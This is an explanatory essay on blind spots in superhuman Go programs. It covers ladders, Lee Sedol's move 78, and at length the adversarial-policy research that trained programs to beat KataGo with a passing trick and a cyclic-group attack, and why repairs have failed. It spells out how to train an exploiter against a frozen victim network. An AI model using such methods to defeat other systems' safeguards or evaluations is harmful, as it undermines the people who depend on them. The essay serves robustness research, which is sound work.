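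If White already has a stone on 16-16, the staircase runs into it, and White's group gains enough liberties to escape. Black is then left with a long line of weak stones that White can attack. Before starting, Black therefore has to know whether the capture will work, which depends on a stone on the other side of the board. A human traces the zigzag by eye to see what it meets.

Ladders were surprisingly difficult for networks trained by self-play. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, and Leela Zero sometimes misread them even when it was very strong. A network evaluates a position in a fixed number of layers and has no built-in way to repeat a simple step until the ladder reaches the edge of the board. Tree search can follow the ladder move by move, but it needs at least 59 visits along a single line to reach the end. If the value network misjudges the ladder partway through,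 the search may switch to other moves before reaching the end.

David Wu's solution was to calculate ladders separately. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the information KataGo's network receives about each point on the board. Besides the stones, it includes whether a ladder can capture the stones there now, whether one could have done so one or two turns ago, and whether a move there would catch the opponent in a ladder. A conventional routine calculates this, so the network only has to learn what the results imply for the rest of the game. The network receives this information for every position it evaluates during the search, including possible future positions.

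For a training run of about two days, Wu removed all such Go-specific inputs and two small adjustments to how the program ends games. This version was 161 Elo points weaker than the complete one after the same amount of training computation. Wu also removed inputs about liberties and safe territory, so the result does not show how much the ladder inputs contributed.

KataGo now reads ordinary ladders reliably, but it still needs search and judgement for more complicated ones, in which a player makes a useful threat elsewhere that also places a stone in the ladder's path. The fix depended on Wu already knowing what a ladder was and how to calculate one, so it does not help with patterns that nobody has thought to program.

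### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo's best-known mistake followed a move its search had neglected. In the fourth game, on 13 March 2016, Lee was losing as White when he played move 78, a wedge between two black stones near the centre of the board. According to a participant in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Hassabis said in an interview that the program had given the move a prior probability of less than 1 in 10,000, about the same as for its own move 37. A search may visit other moves tens of thousands of times before trying one with a prior that low, so AlphaGo had probably done little to prepare for it.

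AlphaGo answered badly on move 79. WGBH's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying on Twitter that the value network's output was about 70 per cent at that point and "then dived on move 87". The estimate therefore took eight moves, four by each player, to reflect the mistake. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves (Hassabis, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016).

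The low prior explains why AlphaGo was unprepared, but does not fully explain its bad reply. Once Lee had played the stone, AlphaGo searched from the new position and could examine the possible answers. Huang said in June 2016 that the policy network had failed to guide the search towards the right continuation. He added that DeepMind had fixed the fault and that the program would now keep its advantage after move 78.

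The move probably should not have worked, although professionals called it divine. Michael Redmond at first called it brilliant, but the day after the game he told Garlock he was convinced it "didn't actually work" (*Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, 2016). In 2018 Go players rechecked it with Leela Zero and discussed a refutation on the point directly below Lee's stone (*Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move”*). AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after the move. AI Sensei sells KataGo analysis, but its finding agrees with Redmond's conclusion and Huang's account.

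If Black still had a good answer to move 78, AlphaGo's 70 per cent estimate correctly put it ahead just before it replied. The estimate became wrong when AlphaGo chose move 79, and stayed wrong until move 87. Lee's move was still an excellent choice for a losing player, because it set a problem that AlphaGo failed to solve.

Wu built a further safeguard against neglected moves into KataGo's training. He noticed that random noise in the priors was sometimes insufficient, because a good move could look bad on its first visit and get no others. He therefore guaranteed every move that had received a visit at least

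√(2 × P × N)

visits, where P is the prior after the noise and N is the total number of visits so far. If the noise lifts a move's prior from 0.0001 to 0.02, a search of 600 visits gives it about five. If the move still looks poor, KataGo leaves the extra visits out of the training data, so the policy network does not learn to suggest it.

This makes self-play more likely to discover good moves the network once ignored, but only in positions that self-play reaches. According to beSUCCESS, David Silver told reporters after the game that it was "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". He added that DeepMind had come to Korea partly because internal tests alone rarely revealed such weaknesses. KataGo answers move 78 correctly, but any program that uses a policy network to limit its search can still overlook a move.

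### Playing only for the probability of winning

After its estimate of its chance of winning fell in game 4, AlphaGo began to play moves that seemed pointless even to amateurs. It had shown a milder version of this when ahead, giving away points for no obvious reason. Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, traces this behaviour to AlphaGo's objective, which was to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin.

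Suppose AlphaGo is 15 points ahead and has two safe moves. One keeps the whole lead, and the other gives up 10 points but simplifies the position. If it estimates a 98 per cent chance of winning after the first and 98.5 after the second, it plays the second. When both estimates are 99.9 per cent, tiny errors in the networks determine which move it plays, and AlphaGo may give up the 10 points for no benefit.

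A human would usually keep the extra points, because a larger lead protects against later mistakes. AlphaGo's estimates came from games between strong programs, which rarely lose a five-point lead late in the game, so a larger lead added almost nothing to its chance of winning. Giving points away is therefore a mistake only if the score matters or the program is less reliable than it estimates. Thompson's endgame program gave up pieces in drawn positions for a similar reason.

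AlphaGo's behaviour when losing was a real defect. Kierulf gives moves 87 and 161 as examples. Both made threats that Lee could easily answer, and such moves lose points or use up opportunities that might be valuable later. A strong human who is behind tries to complicate the game and set hard problems, but keeps useful threats in reserve.

The physicist Mile Gu, quoted by 9to5Google, suggested that when all reasonable moves had a low chance of winning, AlphaGo would choose moves that could reverse the game unless the opponent found the one right reply. This is puzzling because AlphaGo's search treated its opponent as equally strong, and such an opponent would always find an easy reply.

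Part of the reason may be that Monte Carlo tree search averages over the replies it examines. Suppose a sensible move gives AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of winning. A crude threat gives it 15 per cent if the opponent answers correctly and 95 per cent otherwise. If the search has spent a tenth of its visits on wrong answers, the threat's average is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.23

and AlphaGo prefers it to the sensible move. With more search, a larger share of the visits goes to the correct answer, and the average falls towards 0.15. A pointless threat can also delay bad news beyond the part of the tree that the search has examined well, as in the horizon effect. DeepMind has not published the search results for these moves, so neither explanation is certain.

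KataGo's network predicts who will win, the final score, and who will own each point on the board. Wu added the score and ownership predictions mainly to speed up learning. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, but the ownership prediction does. Without these two predictions, KataGo was 190 Elo points weaker after the same two days of training computation.

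KataGo also uses the predicted score to choose moves. Its search adds a small bonus for points to the value of winning, and the bonus levels off as the margin grows. In a simplified version, a certain win is worth 1, a certain loss is worth −1, and the bonus is 0.06 for a 15-point lead and 0.02 for a five-point lead. If two moves both have a 99 per cent chance of winning, the one that keeps the larger lead scores 1.04 and the other scores 1.00, so KataGo keeps the points. If the move that keeps the larger lead had only a 95 per cent chance of winning, it would score 0.96, and KataGo would choose the safer move.

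The same bonus discourages pointless threats when KataGo is behind, because losing by five points is better than losing by ten. It has largely eliminated the behaviour seen in game 4, which fits Shin Jin-seo's remark that KataGo takes no desperate risks.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) took a different approach in *SAI*, with a program for the small 9 by 9 board. Their network estimates how the chance of winning would change if one side received extra points. When the program is far ahead, its search can behave as if the lead were smaller, so that losing points still lowers its estimated chance of winning. They tested strong versions against weaker ones that received increasing handicaps, including extra stones. The approach is useful in such games because a program that needs to catch up gradually must distinguish a small deficit from a large one, even when both give it almost no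 chance against an equal opponent.

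## The attack that lets amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Lee Sedol's move 78 worked in one game, and DeepMind corrected the fault within months. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a program to find a plan that would repeatedly beat KataGo, a much stronger program than AlphaGo. The program found two such plans, and strong amateurs have since learned to carry out the second without a computer.

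A position composed by team member Michael Dennis inspired the project. The paper shows a similar position, in which Black wins by connecting separate columns of stones and then capturing a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black immediately connects those two. Otherwise, Black connects any pair. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40 per cent of the time. But KataGo would probably never let such a position arise, so the team wanted an opponent that could start from an empty board, using only ordinary moves and passes.

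### Training against a frozen opponent

In self-play, both sides learn. Wang and colleagues used a method they called victim-play, in which only the adversary learns. The adversary played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo and trained only on positions where it was its turn to move, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search. An ordinary program predicts its opponent's replies with its own networks, but the adversary runs the victim's policy network and picks each reply at random according to the probabilities that network gives.

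Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim defends, and the victim's policy network gives the defence a 5 per cent probability. An ordinary search soon finds the defence, sends most of its visits there, and values the trap at close to zero. In the adversary's search, the victim defends in only about 5 visits out of 100, so the trap is valued at about 0.95. The adversary therefore learns to play moves that this victim answers badly, even if they would be terrible against a good opponent.

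This model of the victim leaves out the victim's search. The team also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could take up to about 2.5 million visits, so they used this version only in smaller tests. The model without search was enough for most purposes.

The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks of layers against 40 in the strongest victim, and needed about a forty-eighth of the computation to run. It started from random weights and would have lost every game against a strong KataGo. The team therefore trained it first against a weak network from early in KataGo's training, and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network without search, they gave the victim 2 visits per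 move, then 4, and so on up to 131,072, and raised the required win rate to 75 per cent. KataGo's method of predicting the score and the owner of each point also helped, because the adversary could learn from games it lost.

The adversary was trained without access to the victim's weights, but it had to be able to run the victim's network on any position, and the victim had to stay the same throughout. Anyone who downloads KataGo has this access. Nobody has it to a human champion, who could not play a million games and would remember earlier ones.

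### The passing trick

The first version of the paper, in 2022, described a simpler exploit. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove them before counting. Computer Go often uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no agreement. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in an area that touches only their stones. Neither player scores for an empty area that touches both colours.

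Suppose KataGo controls 290 points of the board. Its own stones occupy 40 of them, and the adversary has 20 hopeless stones scattered among the rest. The adversary holds the other 71 points, in one corner. Human players would remove the 20 stones and score the game 290 to 71 for KataGo. But if both sides pass before KataGo captures those stones, and the 230 empty points around them are connected, the empty points count for nobody. The adversary then wins by 91 to 40.

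FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, shows the adversary doing this in the games published on its *Pass attack* page. The adversary takes a corner, leaves weak stones in the area KataGo controls, and waits. KataGo passes before it has secured its territory, and the adversary then passes too. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

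KataGo lost these games under scoring rules that its network receives as an input, and it had trained under those rules at least as often as under any others. This weakens the objection that KataGo had won by any human standard and lost on a technicality. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass more like a person, and these could have made it play by the wrong convention, but Wang and colleagues say they had turned them off.

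KataGo's estimates support the objection. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move it put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent in every game, and it predicted an average win of 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. That is a real error under the rules it had to play by, but it is poor evidence of a weakness at Go because it concerns when to stop playing rather than how to play. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, seems to have accepted part of the objection, saying in an online comment that the team was already looking for attacks with "no weird rule technicalities".

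The trick also fails against a superhuman opponent. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15 per cent of games to the standard adversary and 88 per cent to the version that simulated KataGo's search. With 16 visits, it lost only 8 per cent even to the second version. When KataGo played without search, exploiting it took hardly any skill. An older network lost every game to a program that played random legal moves, and the strongest network lost 45 per cent of its games as Black to one that played random moves near the edge. Most wins by such programs came from White's komi, which can decide the game when KataGo passes too early to score much.

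Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until every remaining move lay inside territory the opponent could never take. The patched program was almost as strong as before, and the adversary lost all 1,600 games against it. But the patch also kept the program from passing when it should, in standoffs between two groups where whoever moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. Training the main adversary from scratch against the patched program produced a much more useful attack.

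### The cyclic attack, stage by stage

The second attack captures a cyclic group, a chain of stones that forms a closed ring. For example, 20 black stones might form the edge of a 6 by 6 square in the middle of the board, with a white group inside. The white group fills the 4 by 4 interior except for two separate eyes, so it is alive. The ring has no liberties on the inside and 24 on the outside. If White surrounds the ring, and Black can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group, White can fill those 24 points one at a time and capture all 20 stones. In real games, the white group inside does not have to be alive, as long as it can survive longer than the ring.

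A player can see this coming from far away. FAR AI's *Game analysis* takes a typical game move by move, with the adversary as White and the patched KataGo, searching 1,600 visits per move, as Black:

1. **The opening, moves 1 to 19.** White plays odd, inferior moves. By move 9, Black's estimated chance of winning is over 90 per cent, and a strong human in Black's position would also be well ahead.
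2. **The bait, from move 20.** White starts a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines, which leaves the centre to Black.
3. **The ring, from move 74.** White begins to use the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, Black's stones around them join into a ring in the upper left, and White gradually surrounds the ring from outside. The analysis suggests that Black often leaves White's moves here unanswered because it is already so strong in the area.
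4. **The last chance, move 189.** Several simple moves would still save the ring and win the game by a huge margin. Black plays elsewhere, and after that nothing can save it.
5. **The end.** The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur player on the team who wrote the analysis, thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. White's plan to surround the ring also takes more than a hundred moves, and Black can ruin it with one move at almost any point.

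KataGo doesn't because, in most games, its estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent until very late, often collapsing only one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings wildly first. In another game on the website, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits per move. Its estimate was 91 per cent at move 248, below 1 per cent at its next turn and back above 99 per cent at move 254. It fell below 1 per cent again at move 266, returned to 99 per cent at move 268 and fell for the last time at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on move 273. The adversary's estimates were less extreme and changed much more slowly over its games.

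The adversary developed this plan gradually. Pelrine sampled games from different stages of its training and found no clear strategy in the earliest ones. After about 220 million training steps, it was surrounding large groups that had few liberties and leaving many of its own stones open to capture, so that KataGo overlooked the main danger. This worked only against victims without search. The ring became its usual target at about 270 million steps. Towards 500 million, it learned to complete the trap a few moves earlier, before a search of ordinary length could detect the coming capture.

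One early KataGo network became harder to beat as the attack developed. Even when far ahead, it tended to play safe captures, much as human beginners do when they cannot tell whether a group is in danger, and some of those captures happened to save its large groups. The stronger networks did not use moves to defend stones they rated as safe.

### How often it works and what it costs

The table shows the results of the fully trained adversary, which always used 600 visits per move, against the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating in 2022.

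| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's wins, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100 |
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7 |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman above about 128 visits, so the lower four rows all involve a superhuman opponent. The results against the unpatched program show that the adversary was not exploiting a side effect of the patch.

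More search does help KataGo, but the last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the difference between 82 and 72 per cent could be chance. The attack's true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 83 per cent. The team also ran the 10-million-visit searches on 1,024 parallel threads, which weakens play somewhat for a given number of visits. Even so, KataGo lost most of its games with a search that would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

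The team also tested search on single positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits against a less trained adversary and chose the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. The fully trained adversary's traps are harder to detect. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

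Few of the sample games in FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* are close. At 4,096 visits, it shows eight wins for the adversary, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and two losses, by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the ring, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes. Pelrine analysed ten lost games, and in four of them the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn. In some of these it waited because its search predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, often with moves that a player who is far ahead might make anyway.

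Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The true share may be lower, because the team could only estimate a minimum for KataGo's total. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent as much computation as KataGo, already won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, under 2 per cent of KataGo's 57 million, but its later games took a lot of computation because the victim was searching so much.

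Finding the exploit cost far less than building KataGo, but an ordinary Go player could hardly have afforded it. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wu knew that programs had trouble with rings, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found a reliable way to bring such positions about. Once people had seen the adversary's method, they could copy it for free.

### What "amateur" means

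Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. FAR AI's *Human games* records that he won 14 of 15 games on the Go server KGS against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot built by people outside the team. It was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. In the one game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

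His method follows the adversary's. He builds the inner group, lets the program surround it, then surrounds the program's ring and secures the capture before the program defends. While doing this, he has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had built the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

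Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won every time. A nine-stone handicap gives the weaker player eight extra moves, which are worth roughly 100 points at 12 to 15 points per stone. A professional with that advantage would beat any opponent almost every time. Capturing a large ring can outweigh a 100-point lead because it gains the points under the captured stones and removes the opponent's claim to the area around them.

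Newspapers correctly called Pelrine an amateur, but the word can mislead. He is ranked 6 dan, and the Financial Times placed him one level below the top amateur ranking. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* called him a strong amateur. According to Mezha.Media, he told the Financial Times that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. The attack takes much less skill than ordinary play at KataGo's level, but a player must still surround a large group and hold territory elsewhere. In none of these results did a beginner beat KataGo.

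Tony Wang, a novice, won both his games against the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and both his games against the passing adversary, by more than 250 points each. In a month on the KGS Go server, the cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. Kyu grades are below dan and count down as players improve. The adversary's search predicted KataGo's moves rather than a human's, which may have put it at a disadvantage against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary does badly even against some other versions of KataGo.

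Pelrine deserves credit for beating KataGo, even though a computer devised the plan he used. Chess and Go players regularly prepare with programs, and nobody gives the program credit for their wins. Pelrine also could not memorise the games in advance. He had to learn a general idea and apply it to positions that were new to both him and the adversary.

Wu confirmed both attacks, and other players used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, people using the attack close off the opponent's ways out once they have a winning position, whereas the adversary leaves openings that it predicts KataGo will miss. The commenter adds that most players use the exploit less reliably than the adversary because they have practised it far less.

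Pelrine's nine-stone win and Shin Jin-seo's two-stone match against KataGo in Seoul in 2026 measure different things. Shin played ordinary Go, at which KataGo is stronger than anyone. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he had studied KataGo for months, and some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, gave KataGo nine stones and won by steering the game towards positions that it misjudges.

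Pelrine and Shin also faced different programs. Pelrine played a bot from around the time of the original study, and since December 2022 KataGo has trained on positions taken from the cyclic attack. Pelrine's record therefore does not show that Shin could have won on even terms in 2026 by building a ring. Search alone would not have protected KataGo in Seoul, so any protection would have had to come from the later training. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* gives a figure of 26,000 variations per move. If these correspond to visits, they are far fewer than the million at which the 2022 network still lost 82 per cent of its games. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that new adversaries got past three later defences too.

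### Attacks on other programs

A weakness found only in KataGo might come from some peculiarity of its code, so Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook's researchers. The adversary's search still assumed KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly failed to predict these opponents' moves.

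People had more success with the attack than the adversary did. Besides his win at 100,000 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players used the attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, SAI and the Chinese program FineArt. This fits the commenter's description of how people play. Pelrine had learned what a ring is and why it is worth surrounding, so he could adjust when the opponent moved differently, while the adversary had learned habits that worked against KataGo.

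The evidence for Golaxy, another Chinese program, is weaker. Wang's team pointed to a video in which it misjudges test positions containing rings, but a program that misjudges such positions may still avoid them in a real game.

Nobody has published a test of the attack on AlphaGo itself, which DeepMind never released. AlphaGo used a similar kind of network and search, so it may well have had the same weakness, but nobody has shown that amateurs can beat it. The nearest evidence comes from *Approximate exploitability* (2022), in which Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. Their method was much like victim-play, including the use of the victim's network during search. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent won 90 per cent of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65 per cent when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move.

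It is less clear whether AlphaZero was superhuman at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength, based on three other opponents, ranged from about the top 300 human players to slightly better than Lee Sedol. The result does show that other researchers, working separately on another program, could also train an opponent to beat a self-play program most of the time. The win rate alone does not show whether their opponent used rings.

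### Why a win rate of 3.5 per cent is misleading

The adversary's 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo can look like a failure. Converted into a rating, it looks like the achievement of a top professional. The Elo formula can be turned round to give the gap in rating for any expected score E:

gap = 400 × log₁₀((1 − E) / E)

For E = 0.035, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(27.6), or about 576 points. Wang and colleagues put ELF OpenGo, at the settings they used, at 4,395 or more on a scale where the best human in 2022 had 3,845. They got this figure by assuming that an earlier version would beat the best human at least 90 per cent of the time, since it had won all 20 games against four leading professionals. On that estimate, the adversary's rating is at least

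4,395 − 576 = 3,819

This is only 26 points below the best player in the world, so the formula gives the adversary an expected score of 0.46 against that player. Yet Tony Wang beat the adversary twice, and it reached only 17 kyu against the public on KGS. That is weaker than the old program GNU Go, which plays at 10 or 11 kyu there. In Wang and colleagues' figures, Lee Sedol is 2,068 points above GNU Go, a gap at which the formula gives the weaker player fewer than one win in 100,000 games.

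The adversary beats KataGo and a novice beat the adversary, but the novice would almost certainly lose every game to KataGo. This loop, like the one in rock, paper, scissors, is called non-transitivity. The adversary's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo at 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of 623 Elo points. If the novice were at least as strong as the adversary, as his win would suggest, he should beat KataGo in at least 97 games out of 100.

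The 3.5 per cent win rate therefore measures how often the adversary managed to build and capture a ring against one particular opponent, and is a poor measure of how well it plays Go. Even five wins in 142 games are remarkable, because a 17-kyu player using ordinary moves would be expected to win none. They are good evidence that ELF OpenGo shares the weakness, but they can't be used to estimate how often an adversary trained against ELF OpenGo would win.

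## Why the programs misjudge circular groups and why repairs have not held

KataGo judges most groups very well, but it rates a closed ring of stones as safe even when the ring is about to be captured. In 2023 its developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation for both facts. Later experiments supported one half of it and cast doubt on the other. No attempt to repair the weakness has fully worked, but the attempts also provide evidence about its cause.

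### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu explained his hypothesis in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer computes new numbers for a point from the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, so information spreads one step per layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. KataGo also had a few layers that summarised the whole board, but a summary does not show which stones are connected.

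A network of this kind could learn to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. Suppose a stone in the middle of a row receives a count of three from the east and one from the west, and has one liberty of its own. It passes four to the west and two to the east, and its own total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Every stone in the row gets the right total because the counts stop at the ends. The method also works for groups with branches.

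A count of liberties that moves clockwise around a ring, with no record of where it started, can count the same liberties twice because the ring has no end. Suppose 20 black stones form the edge of a 6 by 6 square, with a living white group inside and eight liberties left outside. The count reaches eight after 20 steps and 16 after 40. Suppose also that Black can save the ring only by capturing the white stones around it, which have 12 liberties. White needs eight moves to capture the ring and Black needs 12 to capture White's stones, so White wins the race even if Black moves first. A count of 16 would make Black seem four moves ahead and free to play elsewhere.

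To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones a count had already passed. Another comment in the discussion compares the failure to do this to a common programming mistake, in which code follows connections without marking the places it has visited. Such code works on trees but fails on loops. The correct method takes up more of the network's capacity and would rarely make a difference. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, and in top professional play a notable one turns up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

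The post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that the misjudgment depends on the ring itself. When he edited positions so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, KataGo judged them correctly, even though the inner group was still surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the inner group.

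Wu's edits are good evidence that closed rings cause the error, but they do not show that the network counts liberties twice. KataGo's network also receives some liberty counts from ordinary code. In Wu's 2019 design, these inputs mark only groups with one, two or three liberties, so they would not correct a count of eight. However, KataGo often remains confident until one move before the capture, when the ring presumably has few enough liberties for the inputs to be right. The network may instead be passing along a more general judgement of safety. Wu allowed for this, saying he was more than 70 per cent confident that his account was right in outline, namely that a convolutional network with too few examples of rings had settled on a method that fails on them.

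### What changes when one stone opens the ring

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing almost identical positions. In one pair, from a team member's game against KataGo, changing the colour of one stone opens the ring. This changes the score by at most one point and does not affect the best next moves or which groups are alive. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

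The team ran both positions through the network without search and compared the activations. Each layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board, which did not happen to a comparable degree in any earlier layer. The same channels stood out in a pair of positions the team had constructed, and more faintly in a pair where the ring was safe anyway. They did not stand out when the team made a similar small change to a position whose ring was already open.

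These channels also differed between the 2022 network and a later version that had trained on ring positions. The network therefore responds to whether a ring is closed, and training on rings changes that response. But the problem may start before layer 26. The two versions began to diverge gradually after about layer 11, and they differed markedly from around layer 16 and especially from layer 21. Wang and colleagues suggest altering the channels as a possible repair but did not test whether this would correct KataGo's evaluation. Their comparison can't be used to distinguish double counting from other errors that affect only rings.

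### A Go program without convolutions

If convolutional networks cause the error because they pass information only between neighbouring points, a network without that restriction might avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They kept KataGo's inputs and outputs but replaced the main part of its network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into 2-by-2-point patches and lets each patch use information from every other patch in every layer.

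Earlier transformers that played Go had been trained on games by people or convolutional programs, and might have inherited the weakness from those games. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, using only games their own transformers had played. They trained a network with four layers, then one with eight and then one with 16, for a total of 563 GPU-days.

They estimated that the program, at 65,536 visits per move, had a rating of 3,974, just above the human record of 3,877. It was probably about as strong as the best humans. A slightly weaker version, which ran its search on 64 parallel threads, won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other to Ryan Li after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner sequence. Li agreed to avoid that sequence in their second game, which the program won. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, and Wu fixed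 it by adding positions from the sequence to the training.

The team then trained the original cyclic adversary further against the transformer. After this training, the adversary won 78 per cent of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring, and found this easier than beating the repaired versions of KataGo. Even without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

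Tseng and colleagues also built a position on an 11 by 11 board that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. When they swapped one stone to open the ring, this estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. The transformer could correct its error in the original position by searching more, and with 2,048 visits it gave White only 6.5 per cent.

Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the blind spot, though they may make it worse. A transformer could also learn to judge groups by passing information between neighbours, even though its design does not require this. For comparison, the team trained a small convolutional network in the same way. It became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, which suggests the transformer has a slight advantage.

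Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error. But a modest increase in depth seems unlikely to help, because their transformer still lost to the ring attack on 13 by 13 boards, where there is less to keep track of. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. It did better on a set of ring positions than a purely convolutional network of similar size, but according to Tseng and colleagues it was still vulnerable.

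### Why self-play does not correct the error

The convolutional programs and the transformer were all trained by self-play. In theory, an ideal form of self-play should produce a player that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that only trains to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock, without becoming harder to beat. In fictitious play, each new version instead learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. Over time, rock, paper and scissors each make up about a third of that average, and no opponent can gain an advantage over a player who chooses among them in those proportions.

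This mixture is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to one in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Go is such a game, so a program that reached an equilibrium would have no weakness for an adversary to exploit.

The proof requires the learner to find a best reply among all possible strategies, but KataGo improves its moves only in positions it reaches, using estimates from its own network. Suppose both sides in a self-play game wrongly rate Black's ring as safe. White's search then gives few visits to the plan of surrounding it, and Black doesn't defend it. The ring usually survives, which seems to confirm that it was safe. An opponent that rated rings differently would attack and expose the mistake, but in self-play both sides use the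 same network.

Two findings fit this explanation. The transformer and the convolutional comparison network both became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less so as they improved, as one would expect if more self-play produced very few useful examples. When Wu started a small share of KataGo's games from ring positions, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months, which supports the part of his hypothesis about too few examples.

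Self-play is the main suspected cause, but this is still unconfirmed. Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network but not the training method, so they could not tell whether the fault comes from self-play or from a more general tendency of neural networks to learn shortcuts. A better test would train the same network with a method that deliberately looks for unfamiliar strategies, then check whether it still misjudged circular groups.

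### Three meanings of robustness

Whether a repair has worked depends on what it was supposed to achieve. Tseng and colleagues define three kinds of robustness.

**Human robustness** means that a program does not make losing mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. The test uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand any of the program's decisions to such a person. The program fails if the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. Because the observer decides when to intervene, the person does not need to know in advance where the program is weak. The word "deliberately" excludes beginners who save a group by accident while capturing stones that were already dead. All the programs in the study fail this test because an amateur could defend against the ring attacks almost every time, usually just by capturing the group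 inside the ring.

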